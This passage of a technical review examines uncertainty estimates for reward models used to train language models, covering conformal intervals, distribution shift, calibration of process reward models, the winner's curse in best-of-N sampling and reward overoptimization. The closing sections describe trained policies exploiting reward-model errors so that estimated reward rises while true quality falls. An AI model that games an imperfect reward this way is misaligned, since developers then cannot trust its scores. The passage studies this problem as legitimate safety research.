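The weights improved training slightly. Across three language models and three datasets, GPT-4o gave models trained with the weights average scores 0.3 to 1.6 points higher, out of 100, than models trained without them. It also preferred their summaries to those of ordinarily trained models in 56% to 64% of comparisons. These results support the weights as a training heuristic but provide no evidence about reward intervals.

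### From labels back to reward differences

*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the original problem because it targets the unobserved reward difference. It builds on *Beyond Prediction* (Zheng, Zhou and Zhu, 2026), which points out that valid sets for an unobserved quantity are impossible without some extra structure. Here, that structure is a known formula for how the hidden quantity produces the observed outcome. For preferences, *LatentCP-DPO* uses the Bradley–Terry model for pairs and the related Plackett–Luce model for rankings.

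The method first builds a conformal set that misses the label with probability at most $\gamma$. It then keeps every reward difference under which a label would fall outside that set with probability at most $\gamma/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is larger than $\gamma$. If the true difference failed this test more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, labels would fall outside the conformal set more than $\alpha \times \gamma/\alpha = \gamma$ of the time, which contradicts the conformal guarantee. The kept differences therefore include the true one with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

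For a pair, the result is simple. If the label set contains only A, the method keeps every reward difference, A minus B, of at least

$$\log\frac{\alpha-\gamma}{\gamma}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, this lower limit is 1.39, which corresponds to a preference probability of 80%. The method never gives an upper limit, because the label set would also contain only A if every annotator preferred A. If the label set contains both responses, the method keeps every possible difference.

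In the running example, the estimated difference of 0.7 means that about a third of annotators prefer the other response. A 99% label set would probably contain both responses, and the guaranteed interval for the difference would then be the whole number line. The fixed-feature interval, from 0.15 to 1.25, is narrower, but it depends on assumptions about the features that the conformal interval does not need.

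Liu and colleagues fit the model that ranks the labels on separate data, so the guarantee holds no matter how that model learned its features. But the guarantee requires the preference formula to be right. If the true preference probabilities differ from the formula's by an average of $\Delta$, the theorem limits the chance of a miss to $\alpha(1+\Delta/\gamma)$. With the values above, an average error of one percentage point raises the limit from 5% to 10%, and an average error of five points raises it to 30%.

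Liu and colleagues then use the sets in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. They train the model to do well under the least favourable reward difference in each set. When the label set contains only A, this favours a preference probability of $1-\gamma/\alpha$, or 80% with the values above, whether the true probability is 82% or 99%. For contested pairs, it pulls the probability towards 50%. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting bias can remain however many unlabelled prompts the training uses, and in their simulations the policy's shortfall levelled off above zero.

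The main experiments used rankings of six responses from the Nectar dataset, with $\alpha = 0.30$ and $\gamma = 0.20$. For pairs, these values would make the lower limit −0.69, so a set supporting A would include reward differences at which two thirds of annotators prefer B. The training objective would also favour a preference probability of 50% for every pair. Rankings carry more information, and with them the method produced conformal sets of rankings 2.8% smaller than those from ordinary DPO at the same target coverage. Accuracy on pairs was practically unchanged, at 66.6% against 66.5%. These figures concern observed rankings and don't measure the coverage of the reward sets.

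### When the policy moves away from the calibration data

All of these guarantees hold only if new responses resemble the calibration responses, but reinforcement learning is meant to change the responses. Tibshirani and colleagues extend conformal prediction to covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the distribution of outcomes for a given input stays the same. For preferences, this means the language model writes different responses, but people would judge any given response as before.

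Each calibration response gets a weight $w_i$, which is its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. The new response has a weight $w$ of its own. Starting from the smallest calibration error, the developer adds up the shares

$$\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j + w}$$

until the total reaches the target coverage, and uses the error at that point. The new response's own share, $w/(\sum_j w_j + w)$, counts as an infinite error, because its real error is unknown.

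Suppose the new policy writes more responses like the two with the largest of the nine earlier errors, so those two have weight 2 and the other seven have weight 0.5. For a new response with weight 1, the 80% interval must extend 1.6 on either side instead of 1.2. For a new response with weight 2, the interval is infinite because the nine calibration responses make up only 79% of the total weight, less than the required 80%.

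Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise with five input variables. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes without a shift and 82.2% with one. Under the shift, the true weights raised coverage to 90.8%, and weights estimated from unlabelled data raised it to 91.0%. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that correct coverage requires knowing the weights exactly or approximating them well, and this is much harder with many input variables.

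Language models have an advantage here because both policies assign an explicit probability to every response. If the prompts stay the same, $w$ is the ratio of the two probabilities. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to estimate how often a new policy would break a safety rule.

But the ratio multiplies over tokens, so small changes compound. Suppose the logarithm of $w$ is normally distributed. Its average over the new policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policies. With 10,000 calibration responses, a 95% interval would be infinite for about 2% of new responses at a divergence of 2, 10% at 3, 40% at 5 and almost 90% at 10. A divergence of 10 is not extreme, since 200-token responses reach it when each token is, on average, about 5% more likely under the new policy.

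If the old policy could never have produced a response, the ratio is undefined and the theorem doesn't apply. More often, the old policy could have produced it, but the calibration set contains nothing similar. With correct weights, the interval is infinite or nearly so, which is accurate but uninformative.

Estimated weights can hide this. When Tibshirani and colleagues estimated weights with random forests, some were infinite, so they limited the underlying probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) studies such limits in general. A limit keeps the intervals finite by treating the rarest responses as more common in the calibration data than they were. Coverage for those responses then depends on whether their errors resemble those of the other responses.

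Prinster and colleagues limit the policy instead of the weights. Their method rejects some of the new policy's responses so that the ratio never exceeds a chosen bound, which keeps the system close to responses it has data for. They warn that using prediction sets to choose a policy invalidates the sets' coverage guarantee, because the policy then depends on the calibration data.

Another approach computes the weights from a coarse description of each response. *CS-WCP* (2026) divides the inputs to an AI judge into a fixed number of groups and allows for uncertainty in how common each group has become. In *Range-GRPO*, Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) summarise each response with a small set of judgments from a language model and update the weights as the policy changes. They note that UARM does not make this correction.

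This makes overlap much easier, because a new response only has to share its summary with some calibration responses. But Lee and colleagues must assume that responses with the same summary have the same distribution of true rewards before and after training. Suppose 80% of the calibration answers that the judge called well argued were correct. If the policy learns to write wrong answers that the judge also calls well argued, only 50% of the new answers with that verdict might be correct. The weights would adjust for how often the judge gives the verdict, but the interval would still use errors from the calibration answers, 80% of which were correct.

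## Are reported reward uncertainties calibrated on unfamiliar data?

Reward models often score responses from a different source than the preferences they were trained on. *RewardUQ* tests four uncertainty methods in this situation by training reward models on one collection of preferences and measuring their accuracy and calibration on a separate benchmark, RewardBench. The benchmark contains paired responses covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

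### What RewardUQ compared

Each method produces a reward and a spread. The interval is the reward plus or minus the spread multiplied by a scaling factor.

| Method | Source of the spread | Members | Scaling factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | Small neural networks on a frozen backbone | 20 | 2 |
| Adapter ensemble | Low-rank adapters throughout the backbone, each with its own head | 8 | Not stated |
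| Dropout | Randomly switching off last-layer features of a fine-tuned language model | 20 | 2 |
| Bayesian linear head | Unweighted last-layer Laplace on a frozen backbone | 1 | 0.5 |

The backbones were Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The adapter and dropout methods need more computing power, so the experiments included them only for backbones with up to 4 billion parameters. Training used UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), the Skywork preference dataset (77,000) or the Tulu 3 preferences (273,000).

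The researchers chose each method's settings on about 1,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs. They discarded settings with a calibration error above 0.05 for predictions or 0.01 for bounds, then took the one with the highest ranking score. This score treats a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. If $w$ is the accuracy, $t$ the share of pairs that are confident and right, and $f$ the share that are confident and wrong, the score is

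$$\frac{t}{w + 0.2(1-w)} - \frac{f}{(1-w) + 0.2w}.$$

For a model with 80% accuracy, the ranking score is 0 if the intervals are infinitely wide and 0.40 if they have zero width. It is 0.46 if the model ranks 50% of pairs confidently and correctly and 5% confidently but wrongly. The score therefore penalises uselessly wide intervals, but a model can also do fairly well without any uncertainty estimate.

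The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings but scored below the head ensemble on UltraFeedback. The choice of backbone and its size mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods with frozen backbones scored much higher with Skywork than with Qwen3, where they scored below the adapter and dropout methods. Larger models scored higher, with diminishing returns, because confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose.

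### What the calibration errors can detect

For the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models trained on UltraFeedback, *RewardUQ* reports calibration errors on RewardBench below 0.1 for predictions and below 0.01 for bounds. Across all the models, the errors were typically below 0.10 for predictions and 0.04 for bounds, but the bound error rose sharply for the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. The upper limits on UltraFeedback were 0.05 for predictions and 0.01 for bounds, so calibration was probably somewhat worse on RewardBench, although we can't tell by how much from upper limits alone.

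As noted earlier, an interval from 0 to 1 has no bound error, but a zero-width interval can also have a low bound error. Its bound error is exactly half the prediction error, because counting each pair in both orders makes overestimates and underestimates equal. A prediction error of 0.02 therefore gives a bound error of 0.01 even when the bounds have zero width. If the prediction error is 0.08, a bound error below 0.01 is more informative, because the bounds must be wide enough to cover most of the average overconfidence.

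Averaging within bins hides larger mistakes. Suppose a model predicts a preference probability of 70% for each of 1,000 pairs, with an interval from 60% to 80%. In half of the pairs, the response the model favours contains a factual error that the backbone can't detect, and 45% of annotators prefer that response. In the other half, 95% of annotators prefer the favoured response. The observed frequency across all the pairs is 70%, so both calibration errors are zero, but none of the 1,000 intervals contains the true probability for its pair.

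Poor features are hard to notice when preference labels are the target. RewardBench has one label per pair, which can't show whether the true probability was 45%, 70% or 95%. Calibration concerns the average over all pairs that the model scores alike, so a reward head can be well calibrated on familiar data however poor its features are.

A shift in the data can expose part of the problem. If 80% of the pairs in a new dataset contain the hidden error instead of 50%, the observed frequency falls to 55%, outside the bounds. But a new dataset in which 50% of the pairs contain the error would not expose it, so good calibration on one benchmark is weak evidence of good calibration on the next.

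Another problem is that *RewardUQ* gives no reason for the scaling factors. The unweighted spread of the Bayesian head is never larger than the Laplace standard deviation, so with a factor of 0.5, the interval for a single reward contains at most 38% of the Laplace posterior, and at most 20% when the data outweigh the prior.

Bounds on a preference probability can be relatively wider because they add the widths for both responses. In the running example, the reward difference is 0.7, the features are (2, 1.5) and (1, 1), and the prior is weak. This method then gives an interval from 0.44 to 0.96, with about 64% coverage even if the features are known. Subtracting (1, 1) from both feature vectors changes no preference, but it narrows the interval to 0.64–0.76 and lowers coverage to 18%.

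### Why a better backbone helps frozen features

Training on about 26 million preference pairs shaped the Skywork features so that a simple head could compute a reward from them. A new head on those features can therefore approximate annotators' preferences well with relatively little data. A head on a frozen generic language model can't account for a quality that the model's features don't express. The adapter and dropout methods change the backbone during training, so they depend less on its initial features.

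None of this shows that uncertainty about the features is negligible. A better backbone brings the projection target closer to the true reward, but noise in the labels used to train the backbone still affects the features. Measuring that effect would require redrawing those labels, retraining the backbone and checking how much the reward differences change. *RewardUQ* uses only one Skywork backbone of each size, so it can't measure this. Accuracy can't replace this measurement, because Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models were about equally accurate and still disagreed.

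If anything, the result suggests that features deserve more attention, since they affected performance more than the choice of uncertainty method did, yet a fixed-feature interval treats them as known. But replacing a generic backbone with a specialised one is a much bigger change than redrawing its labels, so the improvement doesn't estimate the variance that the interval leaves out. The 26 million pairs may also include many that resemble RewardBench, which would make the benchmark less unfamiliar to Skywork than to Qwen3.

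Fine-tuning the backbone can also make a reward model less reliable on unfamiliar data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained strong language models on preference labels from weaker ones. The resulting reward models could do well on data like their training data but fail on other preference datasets. The paper's evidence suggests that training moved their features towards whatever distinguished responses in the original dataset. Limiting how far the features could move from the pretrained ones improved transfer and kept performance competitive on the original data. These experiments measure accuracy rather than uncertainty, but an interval that treats the features as fixed would not widen to reflect this movement.

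### Process reward models and harder maths problems

Process reward models score the individual steps of a solution, usually to a maths problem. The score is often read as the probability that a language model continuing from that step will reach the right answer. Researchers can measure this probability, unlike a reward, by sampling many continuations and counting the correct ones.

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured the calibration of process reward models on solutions from six language models. They generated eight solutions per problem and eight continuations from each step. The problems came from MATH500, which resembles the data used for recalibration, and from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which is much harder. Their main reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, tended to overestimate success, especially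 for weaker language models and harder problems. Its calibration error was 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500 and 0.24 to 0.51 on AIME.

Some error is unavoidable if the same score is used for every language model, because a weak model might succeed 20% of the time from a given step and a strong one 80% of the time.

Park and colleagues recalibrated the scores using 500 problems from the MATH training set. They replaced the output layer with one that predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability, and trained it together with small adapters in every fourth layer of the backbone. Simpler corrections, such as temperature scaling, map the original score to a new one without processing the problem again. These helped in some cases on MATH500 but typically failed on AIME.

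*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) instead keeps the backbone fixed. It learns a full distribution for the success probability from the backbone's features, using optimal transport, a method for mapping one distribution onto another. The table compares calibration errors on AIME for the same process reward model. The second column is the average success rate of a single attempt, which is roughly the error of a model that always predicts zero.

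| Language model | Always predicting zero | Park and colleagues, before | After | Ma and colleagues, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
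| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.42 |

Both methods reduced the error considerably, but after Park and colleagues' recalibration, only R1-Qwen-7B has a clearly lower error than a constant prediction of zero would give (second column). The errors may be low mostly because the model learned that AIME problems are hard. Park and colleagues warn that a predictor can get a low binned calibration error by giving the same answer every time. All six of Ma and colleagues' errors are higher than those of the constant prediction.

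We would expect this difference between the two methods if fixed features limit how well a correction transfers. Ma and colleagues also tried quantile regression with a single linear layer on the fixed features, which left AIME errors of 0.42 to 0.55. But the two papers report different errors before recalibration for what should be the same process reward model, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to distribution shift. Their MATH500 errors of 0.03 to 0.24 are probably too low, because they were measured partly on problems used in fitting.

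If a process reward model overestimates the chance of success, a system that relies on it to set the number of attempts will make too few. When each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, the system needs 44 attempts for a 99% chance of at least one correct answer. If the model estimates the success rate at 50%, the system stops after seven, which gives only a 52% chance. When Park and colleagues used the original scores to set the number of attempts on MATH500, the system made about one attempt per problem out of a possible 64. Llama-3.2-1B then solved 22.8% of the problems, hardly more than with a single attempt. With recalibrated scores it solved 46.2% using 64% of the maximum number of attempts, close to the 47.6% it reached with all 64.

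The recalibrated model's 10% quantile is meant to be a lower bound that 90% of success probabilities exceed. The calibration errors above use only the 50% quantile, so they don't test this bound. Park and colleagues' theoretical guarantee for the bound assumes that new problems are exchangeable with the calibration problems. That assumption doesn't hold when the calibration problems come from MATH and the new ones from AIME.

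### Good ranking with poor calibration

A reward model can score correct answers above incorrect ones even when its probabilities are wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, found this with a judge built by their company, FuturixAI, which estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated it by fitting two parameters to 1,024 answers to MATH problems. On problems that a small language model mostly failed, the average predicted probability was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. A correct answer still scored higher than an incorrect one 89% of the time.

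A change in difficulty alone can cause this. In the calibration data, 36% of the answers were correct. If the hard problems differed only in having fewer correct answers, the right correction would subtract about 1 from each answer's log odds, turning a predicted 50% into 27%. The ranking would stay the same. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

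Calibrating on one subject had mixed results on others. Fitting two parameters to MATH lowered the calibration error in all four other domains tested, by 0.01 to 0.03. However, the error on code was still 0.14, and code answers with an uncalibrated score above 0.9 were correct only 74% of the time. The same procedure made calibration worse in all four domains when applied to a standard judge with the same backbone.

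Agnihotri and Kapoor also passed the raw scores of a Skywork reward model through $\sigma$ and read the results as probabilities that single answers were correct. The average probability was 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct. This is a poor test of the reward model's preference probabilities, since a single reward has no natural zero. But the result shows why a developer can't read a raw reward as a probability of correctness.

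Several other tests measure error detection rather than calibration. *CAMEL* (2026) found that accuracy rose steadily with a language model's confidence in its verdict on three preference datasets, but those datasets were used for training. The test of UARM by Pan and colleagues also measured error detection with no shift between datasets.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) compared uncertainty on ordinary chat with uncertainty on five specialised datasets. Two baseline methods gave much the same uncertainty in every domain, so their estimates didn't show that the data were unfamiliar. A method whose uncertainty rises on unfamiliar data could still give intervals of the wrong width. If its uncertainty doubles but the typical error triples, a 95% interval that was correct on familiar data would cover the true reward only about 81% of the time, assuming normal errors.

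An uncertainty estimate that works well for one purpose may not work well for another. In one image-classification comparison from *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), an ensemble of neural networks ranked first for choosing which images to label but eleventh for recognising unfamiliar images.

### A known target for the mean but not the width

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, measure calibration against a better target than single labels. Their reward model takes example preferences along with the prompt and outputs a Beta distribution for the preference probability. In a test on moral dilemmas, they reversed a chosen share of the example preferences and checked whether the model's preferences shifted to match. Because they set the share, they knew what the model should predict. The reward model had a lower calibration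 error than a language model acting as a judge.

But this tests the mean of the distribution, not its width. Hong and colleagues prove that their training loss is lowest when the concentration of the Beta distribution, which determines how narrow it is, equals $2 + N/\lambda$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the weight of a penalty that the developer chooses. For a predicted probability of 70% with 16 examples, this implies a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points if $\lambda = 1$ and 4 points if $\lambda = 0.1$. They tried both values. The formula doesn't depend on how wrong the model tends to be on unfamiliar data, so the width can't be read as an estimate of the model's error.

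### How to measure coverage

None of these tests measures how often an interval for a reward difference contains the true difference on unfamiliar data. Liu, Lu and Sun measured coverage for single rewards over 2,000 simulated datasets, but they gave the estimator the correct features. A more realistic test would have the model learn its features from labels with a known source.

1. Choose a large reward model as the truth, and use its Bradley–Terry probabilities to draw labels for a set of training pairs. The model under test should come from a different family, so that its features can't simply reproduce the true reward.
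2. Train the model under test, including whatever parts of the backbone developers would normally train, and compute 95% intervals for reward differences. Do this for pairs like the training data and for pairs from an unfamiliar dataset.
3. Draw new labels and repeat the training about 100 times, keeping the test pairs the same.
4. For each test pair, count how many of the 100 intervals contain the true difference.

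Gleave and Irving already used labels from a known model, but measured how well disagreement correlated with error. Repeating the training would also show why intervals fail. The gap between the average estimate and the truth is the bias, and the spread of the estimates is the variance that the intervals should have reflected. Comparing that spread with the spread from refitting only the head, on a backbone kept from one run, would show how much of the variance comes from the features.

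In the running example, where error in the features lowers coverage to 82%, 100 runs would measure coverage for one pair to within about 8 percentage points. Adding test pairs can't replace more runs, because one badly trained backbone can affect many pairs. For a reused backbone such as Skywork, the test would also have to redraw the preferences the backbone was earlier trained on and repeat that training, which would take far more resources.

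Real annotators may not behave like any reward model, so a test with people is also necessary. Researchers could collect 200 labels for each of 300 unfamiliar pairs and check whether the interval for each preference probability contains the observed share of labels favoring that response. Even with these 60,000 labels, the observed share for each pair would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Because of this error, a correct 95% interval as wide as the running example's, from 54% to 78%, would contain the observed share about 91% of the time, so the benchmark should be 91%. Process reward models are easier to test because sampling more continuations requires no annotators. With eight continuations, the standard error for one step's success probability can be as high as 18 percentage points, but 400 continuations reduce the maximum to 2.5.

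## Do the intervals hold for responses selected because they score highly?

The coverage test just described fixes its test pairs before anyone sees a score, but best-of-N sampling scores the responses first and keeps the one with the highest estimate. This favours responses that the reward model overrates. The intervals can therefore cover the true reward of each response 95% of the time and still miss the true reward of most selected responses.

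### Coverage for the winner

Suppose N responses to a prompt have the same true reward, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a known standard error. The winner is then the response with the largest error, and its 95% interval contains the true reward only if that error is between −1.96 and 1.96 standard errors. This has probability

$$0.975^N - 0.025^N.$$

If the responses are equally good, the interval for the highest-scoring one has coverage of exactly 95% with two responses, 67% with 16 and 4% with 128. With the running example's standard error of 0.283, the best-scoring of 128 such responses would look about 0.73 better than it is, which is more than the estimated difference of 0.7 in that example.

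In practice the errors are correlated, because every score uses the same estimated weights. An error that all N responses share doesn't change which one scores highest, so only the part of the error that differs between responses affects selection. The table shows coverage when every pair of errors has the same correlation.

| Responses | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
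| 2 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 16 | 67% | 81% | 92% |
| 128 | 4% | 57% | 88% |

Real differences in quality between responses help in the same way. If the errors are independent and true rewards have the same variance as the errors, coverage for 16 and 128 responses is the same as with a correlation of 0.5. If true rewards have nine times the variance of the errors, coverage is the same as in the last column.

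Shared error protects coverage less than the table suggests, because users mostly care about reward differences. The shared error cancels in a difference, so a correct interval for the difference is narrower. If we compare the highest-scoring of 128 equally good responses with one further response of the same quality, the interval for their difference has 57% coverage, however strongly the original errors were correlated.

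### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this problem the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In the paper's simplest example, three options are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1, so the highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high. This overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raised the average overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 for options whose true values are one standard error apart.

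*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement when both true values and errors are normal:

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_N.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the estimates, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_N$ is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, about 1.8 for N = 16 and 2.6 for N = 128. If true rewards vary as much as the errors and the standard error is 1, the best of 128 responses has an estimated reward 3.7 above average, and about half of that difference is real. The selected response's true reward keeps rising with N in this model, so selection can invalidate the interval while still choosing good responses.

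Smith and Winkler's remedy is to put a prior on the true values and rank the options by their posterior means. In the example, this shrinks the winner's estimate from 3.7 above average to 1.8. If the prior and the error model are right, the winner's 95% credible interval has 95% coverage on average over the prior, however many responses the winner beat.

The prior in last-layer Laplace could in principle correct for selection. But using a weak prior means assuming that true rewards vary far more than the errors do, in which case selection would do little harm even without a correction. Otherwise, the interval fails much as an ordinary one does.

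### Intervals designed for winners

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2021) develops corrections that need no prior. They target the true value of the option that scored highest in the data, which may not be the best option.

The simplest correction is a projection interval, which covers all N candidates at once, as Berk and colleagues' intervals do for selected features. If the errors are independent, the multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 to 2.95 for 16 responses, which makes the interval 50% wider, and to 3.54 for 128 responses, which makes it 81% wider.

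A conditional interval accounts for how far the top response's estimate is above the runner-up's. It works like the conditional intervals for the lasso, with the runner-up's estimate as the cut-off. If the top response leads by three standard errors, the interval runs from 2.0 standard errors below its estimate to 2.0 above, almost the same as the ordinary interval. If it leads by one standard error, the interval runs from 3.9 below to 1.9 above. The highest-scoring of 128 equally good responses leads by only about a third of a standard error on average, and with that lead the interval reaches 11 standard errors below the estimate.

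Andrews and colleagues therefore also propose a hybrid interval, which uses the conditional method but always stays within a projection interval slightly wider than the standard one. In simulations based on their applications, hybrid intervals were typically shorter than both the conditional and the projection intervals.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) adjusts the interval's width to the number of responses that score close to the top, and its method allows any dependence between the errors. If 10 of 128 responses are close to the top and the rest are far behind, the multiplier on the standard error is about 2.8. It approaches 1.96 when the top response is far ahead of the rest.

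Andrews and colleagues also tested the prior-based remedy on estimates of economic mobility in American neighbourhoods. Shrinking the estimates towards a normal prior reduced the winner's curse but didn't eliminate it, because the prior fully corrects the bias only when it matches the distribution of true values.

All of these methods are practical for best-of-N. With a fixed backbone, the covariance between the errors of two responses is $\phi^\top V\phi'$, so the developer can use $V$ to compute the joint distribution of the errors for 128 responses.

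But the corrections account only for errors that $V$ describes, and omitting feature error lowers coverage much more for a selected response than for one chosen in advance. In the running example, the fixed-feature variance is 0.08 and the true variance is 0.17. Suppose these variances apply to each of several equally good responses, with independent errors. The ordinary interval covers 82% of the time for a response chosen in advance, but only 22% of the time for the highest-scoring of 16. Even the projection interval for 128 responses, with its multiplier of 3.54, covers only 38% of the time for the highest-scoring one.

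Splitting the preferences doesn't fully solve this either. A developer could rank the responses with one reward head and compute the winner's interval with another, fitted to separate preferences. The second head's own errors would then not affect which response won. But if both heads use the same backbone, they share its errors, and a response that won because of such an error would still get a high score from the second head.

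### When more samples make the choice worse

Selection also favours responses whose scores are more uncertain. If 16 responses are equally good, but half have scores with an error variance of 0.08 and the other half have scores with an error variance of 0.17, the highest-scoring response comes from the more uncertain half nearly three times in four.

Sampling more responses can lower the true quality of the highest-scoring one if bad responses have more variable scores than good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses best-of-N by comparing the highest-scoring correct response with the highest-scoring incorrect one. For example, suppose half of all responses are correct and scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct responses, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for incorrect ones. The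 best of 4 is then correct about 65% of the time, but the best of 128 is correct 43% of the time and the best of 10,000 about 6%, because nearly all of the highest scores belong to incorrect responses.

### Training a policy on the reward

Best-of-N picks from N responses written by the original language model, so it makes no response more than N times as likely as before. Its KL divergence from the original model is $\log N - 1 + 1/N$ when there are no ties, or 3.9 for N = 128. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. In one experiment by Ono and colleagues, the true reward of an ordinarily trained policy peaked at a divergence of around 100. Best-of-N would need about $10^{44}$ samples to reach that divergence.

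Training therefore adds a problem that the corrections for winners do not address. Those corrections assume a fixed list of candidates whose errors have a known distribution. But a trained policy can write responses that the original model would almost never have produced, and the preference data may contain no evidence of how well the features represent those responses.

The classic evidence comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and measured the gold reward as they optimised against the smaller models. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, their curve for reinforcement learning is

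$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The gold reward rises, peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then falls. According to this formula, it returns to its starting level when $d$ is $e$ times its value at the peak, which makes the divergence about 7.4 times as large. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model's size and its training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data, so a developer can't use the curve to work out how many more labels would postpone the decline by a given amount.

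The same curve fits methods that train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaced the gold reward with win rates judged by GPT-4 and found that the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the divergence.

More recent experiments show that the reward model becomes less accurate as training changes the policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls a response unsupported if it contains a token that a model of the preference data would never have produced at that point. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses but only 58.1% of those with unsupported ones, and unsupported responses became more common during training. Ono and colleagues found that the reward model's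 accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, while the reward it assigned kept rising.

These experiments measure accuracy rather than coverage. But where the scores are barely better than guesses, an interval based on the original preferences would have to widen a lot to stay correct. A fixed-feature interval widens only if the last-layer features look unusual.

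### Ranking by a lower bound

A common defence is pessimism, which means choosing the response with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate. If $\hat r(y)$ is the estimated reward and $s(y)$ its standard error, the rule maximises

$$L(y) = \hat r(y) - k\,s(y).$$

Choosing the candidate with the highest lower bound, $L(y)$, might help because it limits the loss from choosing a very uncertain response. Suppose every candidate's true reward is within $k$ standard errors of its estimate, and let $L(y)$ be the estimate minus $k\,s(y)$. Let $y^\star$ be the best candidate and $\hat y$ the one chosen. The true reward of $\hat y$ is at least $L(\hat y)$, which is at least $L(y^\star)$, and the true reward of $y^\star$ is at most $L(y^\star) + 2k\,s(y^\star)$. The loss from choosing $\hat y$ is therefore at most $2k\,s(y^\star)$. Under ordinary best-of-N, where $\hat y$ is the candidate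 with the highest estimate, the limit is $k\,s(y^\star) + k\,s(\hat y)$, which is large if $\hat y$ is very uncertain. For example, if $k = 1.96$, the best response has a standard error of 0.1 and best-of-N chooses a strange one with a standard error of 1, the limit is 0.39 when choosing by lower bound and 2.16 under best-of-N.

Liu, Lu and Sun prove a similar result for their intervals. The expected loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and depends on how well the preference data cover the best responses, not all responses. But the proof relies on the much wider bound that covers the errors in all the weights at once, so the theorem doesn't justify ranking responses by the usual 95% lower bound.

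Ranking responses by the lower bound of each one's reward also depends on the origin of the feature space. For the earlier pair, with features (2, 1.5) and (1, 1), the 95% lower bound is higher for the second response even when the first response's estimated reward is 0.5 higher. Subtracting (2, 1.5) from both feature vectors changes no preference probability, but it makes the lower bound higher for the first response. Subtracting the candidates' average features would at least make the choice independent of the origin.

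### The test on 805 prompts

Liu, Lu and Sun tried pessimism on responses from a version of Mistral 7B, which generated 128 for each of 805 prompts. They ranked the responses with the reward model they had trained on PRISM, then scored the chosen ones with a second reward model, Eurus-RM-7B.

| Responses per prompt | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
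| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The lower bound did slightly better at every N. Both scores peaked at 40 responses and then fell by about 50 points, so using the lower bound barely slowed the decline. Stopping at 40 responses would have improved the score roughly nine times as much as switching to the lower bound at 128.

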